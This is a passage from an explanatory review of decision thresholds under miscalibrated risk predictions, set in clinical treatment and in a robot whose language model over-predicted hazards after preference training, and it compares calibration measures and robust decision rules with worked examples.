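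| Patients with known outcomes | Error in the estimated ECE |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The constants can make the error smaller in practice. In Bairaktari and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 samples and ten bins, the standard deviation of the estimate ranged from 0.011 to 0.065. It was highest when the true risk was U-shaped and the logistic regression could not fit it. The average estimate in that case was 0.064, about the same as its standard deviation.

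Even an error of 0.01 can matter, because the ECE cut-off falls abruptly. When t* = 5%, the decision can depend on whether α is 0.05 or 0.053, and a hospital with 1,000 outcomes could hardly tell these two values apart.

The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. For the support vector machine on MEPS, Hansen and colleagues found a worst-group error of 0.376 with the binned ECE but 0.186 with a smoothed version. The two measures generally agreed better in larger groups. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Okati, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) proposed a single score for calibration across groups that gives more weight to groups with a clearer signal. They found that the score became noisy without those weights, but the weighted score gives little information about a small group with few outcomes.

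A cautious doctor could add a safety margin to the estimate. For a group of 50 patients, however, a margin of 0.27 alone would mean treating everyone when t* is below about 21% and no one when it is above about 79%. The bound is least certain for small groups, and a model trained mostly on other people is also most likely to be wrong about them. A wide margin protects these groups from the model's errors but denies them most of the model's benefits.

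Bairaktari and colleagues propose rounding predictions before acting on them, as well as when measuring their error. The doctor rounds a patient's predicted risk to a coarse scale and acts as if the result were the true risk. They pair this with a new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), which sets the coarseness of the scale according to the size of the error. SCDL limits swap regret, the amount a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another. When the choice is whether to treat, the replacements include treating everyone and treating no one, so limiting swap regret also limits clinical harm.

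The error in estimating SCDL shrinks roughly as T^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate. With 1,000 patients, those factors could cancel SCDL's theoretical advantage over the binned ECE, but in the simulations SCDL had the lower standard deviation in all four cases, at 0.003 to 0.034. SCDL gives only a loose bound on swap regret, which is at most four times SCDL when all utilities are between 0 and 1. Average SCDL in the simulations was between 0.016 and 0.080, so the bound would be about 0.06 to 0.32 per decision. By comparison, the net benefit of treating everyone in the hypothetical population of 1,000 patients was only 0.09 at a 5% threshold.

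Rounding also has odd effects on individual patients. With an SCDL of 0.08, the method rounds predicted risks to multiples of 6.25 percentage points, going up or down at random so that the average stays the same. A predicted risk of 4% becomes 6.25% with a probability of 64% and otherwise becomes 0. With a 5% threshold, chance would decide whether this patient gets treatment. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down gives the same guarantees, but then nobody with a predicted risk below 6.25% would get treatment.

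Rothblum and Yona mentioned coarser predictions as another way to limit the worst-case harm, but they did not pursue the idea because detailed predictions matter in practice. With 1,000 known outcomes, the best scale for estimating the ECE has about ten steps, which is too coarse to represent a 5% threshold.

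## Other ways to act on imperfect predictions, 2024 to 2026

A hospital with enough outcomes to estimate α can also see whether its model's predictions are too high or too low. Rothblum and Yona's formulas cannot use this information, because α limits only the size of the error.

### Correcting a known error

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Alexandre Perez-Lebel and colleagues start from the calibration curve, c(v), the true event rate among people with the prediction v. They prove that if the curve never falls as v rises, the doctor can remove all the regret caused by miscalibration by setting the cut-off where c(v) = t*. Recalibrating the predictions and keeping the cut-off at t* has the same effect and requires the same data. If the curve rises and falls, recalibration still works, but a single cut-off on the original predictions may not be enough.

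Suppose that t* is 5% and a model predicts twice the true risk for everyone.

| Predicted risk | People | True event rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 2% |
| 8% | 300 | 4% |
| 16% | 200 | 8% |

Here c(v) = v/2, which reaches 5% at a prediction of 10%. The MCE is 0.08 and the ECE is 0.038. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Cut-off | People who get treatment | Net benefit (true positives per 1,000) |
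|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve | 10% | 200 | 6.3 |
| Therapeutic threshold | 5% | 500 | 3.2 |
| Conservative threshold (ECE) | 5% | 500 | 3.2 |
| Conservative threshold (MCE) | 2% | 1,000 | −12.6 |

The MCE formula moves the cut-off in the wrong direction, and treating no one would be better. The formula guards against a model that underestimates risk by eight points, but this model overestimates risk.

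Even knowing roughly which way the model errs helps. If the doctor knows only that the model overestimates risk by zero to eight points, a patient predicted at 16% has a true risk between 8% and 16%. Manski's midpoint rule then gives a cut-off of 9%, and the doctor treats the same 200 people as with the full curve.

The curve does not have to be exact either. The loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between c(v) and t*, and a slightly misplaced cut-off affects only people whose true risk is close to t*, so the loss is small. But the curve has to be estimated from data on patients like those the doctor will treat. Without such data, the doctor may have to rely on a guess at α.

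The size of the calibration error is also a poor guide to how much it harms decisions, because a large error may not change any of them. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) define Calibration Decision Loss as the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from recalibrated predictions. They show that this loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. Rothblum and Yona's extreme example is less alarming on this scale, because the regret of 4 caused by an error of five percentage points at t* = 99% is only 4% of the payoff range, which runs from −99 to 1.

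### Different risks behind the same prediction

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure total regret against a doctor who knows every patient's true risk, and divide it into calibration regret and grouping regret. Recalibration removes only the calibration regret. Grouping regret remains because patients with the same prediction can have different true risks, and no cut-off can distinguish between them. The grouping loss is the variance of true risk among patients with the same prediction.

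In the earlier example of 2,000 people with a predicted risk of 4%, half had a true risk of 7% and the other half 1%. The grouping loss is 0.03² = 0.0009. With t* = 5%, a doctor who knew the true risks would treat the first half and gain 10.5 true positives per 1,000 people. Rothblum and Yona's regret is zero here, because the model is perfectly calibrated and no other cut-off would do better.

The grouping loss does not determine the grouping regret, but it does limit it. Writing GL for the grouping loss and c for the average true risk, the limits in units of true positives per person are

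lower limit, if c is below t*: [GL − c(t* − c)] / (1 − t*), but at least 0

upper limit: [√(GL + (c − t*)²) − |c − t*|] / [2(1 − t*)]

In the example, the lower and upper limits are 0.5 and 11.4 per 1,000. The lower limit allows for the possibility that some patients have no risk and the rest have a risk of exactly t*, in which case leaving them all untreated causes no loss. The upper limit is highest when c equals t*, so grouping loss matters most for patients near the threshold.

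Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these ideas on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 data sets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of calibration regret closely matched the gain from isotonic regression (r² = 0.88), while the ECE and MCE correlated very poorly with that gain. Their estimate of grouping regret correlated with the further gain from methods such as fine-tuning with an r² of about 0.5, while standard measures reached at most 0.1. Together, the two estimates predicted the whole gain from fine-tuning well (r² = 0.83).

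Isotonic regression also did better than newer recalibration methods and was at least ten times as fast. Larger gains required fine-tuning or adding a second model, which took up to about ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression.

All these tests used t* as the cut-off, so they did not test the conservative threshold. But they suggest that the α in Rothblum and Yona's formulas is a poor guide to how much loss a model's errors cause at a particular threshold.

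### Regret against the true risks

Dominitz and Manski also compare the doctor with someone who knows the true risks. They look for the predictor and cut-off that together have the smallest maximum regret. Their computed cases have four equally common types of patient, and each type's risk can take 21 values from 0 to 1, which gives 194,481 possible populations. Welfare runs from 0 for untreated illness to 1 for untreated health.

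These are some of their results for t* = 0.5 with unlimited data. Without any data, the maximum regret is 0.50. In the last column, the doctor knows that risk never falls from one type to the next.

| Predictor | Cut-off at 0.5 | Best common cut-off | Cut-off at 0.5, ordered risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population average for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear model | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Logistic model | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
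| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Correct risk for each type | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row shows how much the measured regret depends on the benchmark. Predicting the population average for everyone is perfectly calibrated, so Rothblum and Yona's regret is zero. But if two types are certain to fall ill and the other two to stay healthy, any decision based on the average is wrong for half the patients.

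For the linear model, a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.7 is better than 0.5, although Rothblum and Yona's rule would never move a threshold of 0.5. Moving the cut-off reduces the maximum regret by only 0.04, while switching to the yes-or-no classifier reduces it by 0.21. Knowing that the risks are ordered reduces the linear model's maximum regret by 0.26, but Rothblum and Yona's rule cannot use this knowledge.

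Dominitz and Manski also let t* differ between patients. With thresholds of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 for the four types, a doctor who knows the correct risks but must use one cut-off for everyone has a maximum regret of at least 0.28. A doctor who ignores the data and chooses the safer action for each type has a maximum regret of 0.20. Dominitz and Manski find it curious that the American breast cancer guideline uses the same 1.7% threshold regardless of a woman's age or other illnesses.

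With samples of only 40 patients, the results were usually close to those for unlimited data. The linear model's maximum regret at a cut-off of 0.5 fell from 0.34 to 0.25, because chance variation in the sample sometimes corrected a systematic mistake. The analysis covers only four types of patient. Each combination of predictor and welfare values took about 1.28 billion regret calculations, and computing time is the main obstacle to studying more complex models.

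Dominitz and Manski mistakenly say that regret, as Rothblum and Yona define it, can be negative. The error may come from the 2022 paper, where the same statement appears in the outline. Dominitz and Manski cite the 2023 version, which still measures regret against the best threshold in hindsight.

### When the doctor can trust the predictions

In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Shayan Kiyani and colleagues find that a cautious decision-maker can take predictions at face value if they satisfy decision calibration. For each action, the average prediction must match the event rate among the people for whom the predictions recommend that action. With t* = 5%, the two must match among people with predictions above 5%, and separately among those below. Errors within each group are allowed if they cancel out.

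Suppose 500 people have a predicted risk of 2% and none of them falls ill, while another 500 have a predicted risk of 4% and 6% of them fall ill. Across all 1,000 people, the average prediction and the actual rate of illness are both 3%, so decision calibration holds for this group.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a doctor who wants the highest guaranteed expected utility should then use t* as the cut-off. For a yes-or-no treatment, the doctor's expected utility depends on how many people get treatment and how many events occur among the treated and the untreated. Decision calibration fixes these numbers, so following the predictions gives the same utility in every population that satisfies the condition. In one of those populations every prediction is correct, and no other policy based on the predictions does better there, so none can guarantee a higher utility.

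This does not contradict Rothblum and Yona. If the MCE could be eight percentage points, they would treat a patient with a predicted risk of 4%, because everyone with that prediction might have a true risk of 12%. Decision calibration, which must hold exactly, rules this out unless the model overestimates the risk of other untreated people by enough to compensate.

The two approaches also have different aims. In the example, lowering the cut-off to 3% would gain 5.3 true positives per 1,000 people, so the doctor who trusts the predictions has some regret. But decision calibration would also hold if the true rates were 4% for people with a prediction of 2% and 2% for people with a prediction of 4%. The doctor who maximizes guaranteed utility does not lower the cut-off, because in that population doing so would lose 15.8 true positives per 1,000.

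Suppose the doctor has only a weaker guarantee, that the average prediction matches the overall event rate. Kiyani and colleagues' cautious policy is then to ignore individual predictions and treat everyone if that rate is above t* and no one otherwise.

They tested their method on neural networks that predicted bicycle rentals and Californian house prices. The decisions were how much to staff and how much to invest, with three options for each. They assumed only that the errors were uncorrelated with the predictions, which training to minimize squared error approximately ensures, and did not assume decision calibration. They then compared trusting the predictions with the policy that has the best guarantee under their assumption.

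| Average utility | Bicycles: trust | Bicycles: robust | Houses: trust | Houses: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distribution shift | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst shift for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst shift for trusting the predictions | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The robust policy loses 2% to 4% of the utility when nothing changes and gains 5% to 7% under the shift that is worst for trusting the predictions. If those were the only two possibilities, the robust policy would have higher average utility only if the probability of the shift were above about 37% for bicycles or 45% for houses. Kiyani and colleagues constructed the shifts to be as bad as their assumption allows, so the test does not show how often real shifts are this bad.

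Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, points out that decision calibration can also disappear when the mix of cases changes. In the example with predictions of 2% and 4%, if nine in ten people now have the 4% prediction, the average prediction is 3.8% but the event rate is 5.4%, so treating everyone would be better than treating no one. An MCE bound of two percentage points would still hold, because it applies to each prediction separately.

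Preciado adds calibration conditions to cover such changes. In a simulated control problem with 240 situations, covering every change in a chosen family required three more conditions, and two were enough to remove at least 80.8% of the worst-case bias in the estimated utility. In a separate simulation, a correction designed for the decision reduced expected costs by 2.6%, but a general-purpose correction of the same size reduced them by 3.2% and did better in all 200 repetitions.

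### An inherited threshold in a language model

Further training can also make a threshold out of date. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model that predicts what will happen when a simulated robot pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. The robot cancels the push if the model gives a hazard, such as hitting the object or dropping the cube, a probability above a threshold. At first, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only two percentage points on average.

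Shi and colleagues then trained the model on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. They used the Bradley-Terry objective, a standard way to learn from preferences, which raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. An outcome that never occurs can still win if it is closer to the real outcome than its rival. In two runs, the model ended up giving such outcomes an average of 39% and 43% of the total probability. Many of these outcomes were hazards, so the robot canceled pushes that were worth making.

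| Model | Threshold | Pushes wrongly canceled (share of all situations) | Utility per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.23 | 1.7% | 13.2 |
| After, inherited threshold | 0.23 | 12.8% and 13.2% | 10.3 in both runs |
| After, re-tuned threshold | 0.46 and 0.42 | not listed | 13.4 and 13.1 |

Utility is the number of successful pushes minus three times the number of hazards. Re-tuning the threshold recovered the loss because the training had inflated the probabilities but largely preserved the ranking of pushes by risk. Re-tuning could not help when the model had to choose the best of several pushes. In that task, the model's regret was 4.7 and 5.9 points higher than that of a model trained on the same comparisons with an objective that accounts for the judge's rule.

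The loss of utility also depended on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that falls off the table but ends up on it. When Shi and colleagues removed these outcomes and retrained the models, the models lost less than one point of utility on average compared with the judge-aware model.

A fixed α would not have prevented the wrongly canceled pushes. With 0.23 as t*, Rothblum and Yona's rule leaves the threshold unchanged for any α up to 0.23, and the ECE of the hazard probabilities after training was only 0.077 and 0.095. A larger α would have lowered the threshold when it needed to go up. At α = 0.30, the MCE formula gives 0.16 and the ECE formula gives 0, a threshold that would cancel every push.

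The rule is better suited to the opposite error, in which a model underestimates a severe hazard. Shi and colleagues did not test whether preference training can cause that error. When they raised the penalty for a hazard from the value of three successes to that of nine, the inflated probabilities happened to provide a safety margin, and the model did 5.1 to 6.0 points better than the judge-aware one. Both still did worse than the original model, and the advantage did not last with more training data.

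If one hazard were as bad as 99 successes are good, t* would be about 1%. With α = 0.095, the conservative threshold would limit the worst-case regret, but only by canceling every push. The α would also have to be up to date, since the ECE was only 0.015 before preference training. Measuring α again requires known outcomes, and Shi and colleagues re-tuned the threshold itself using outcomes from only three families of layouts.
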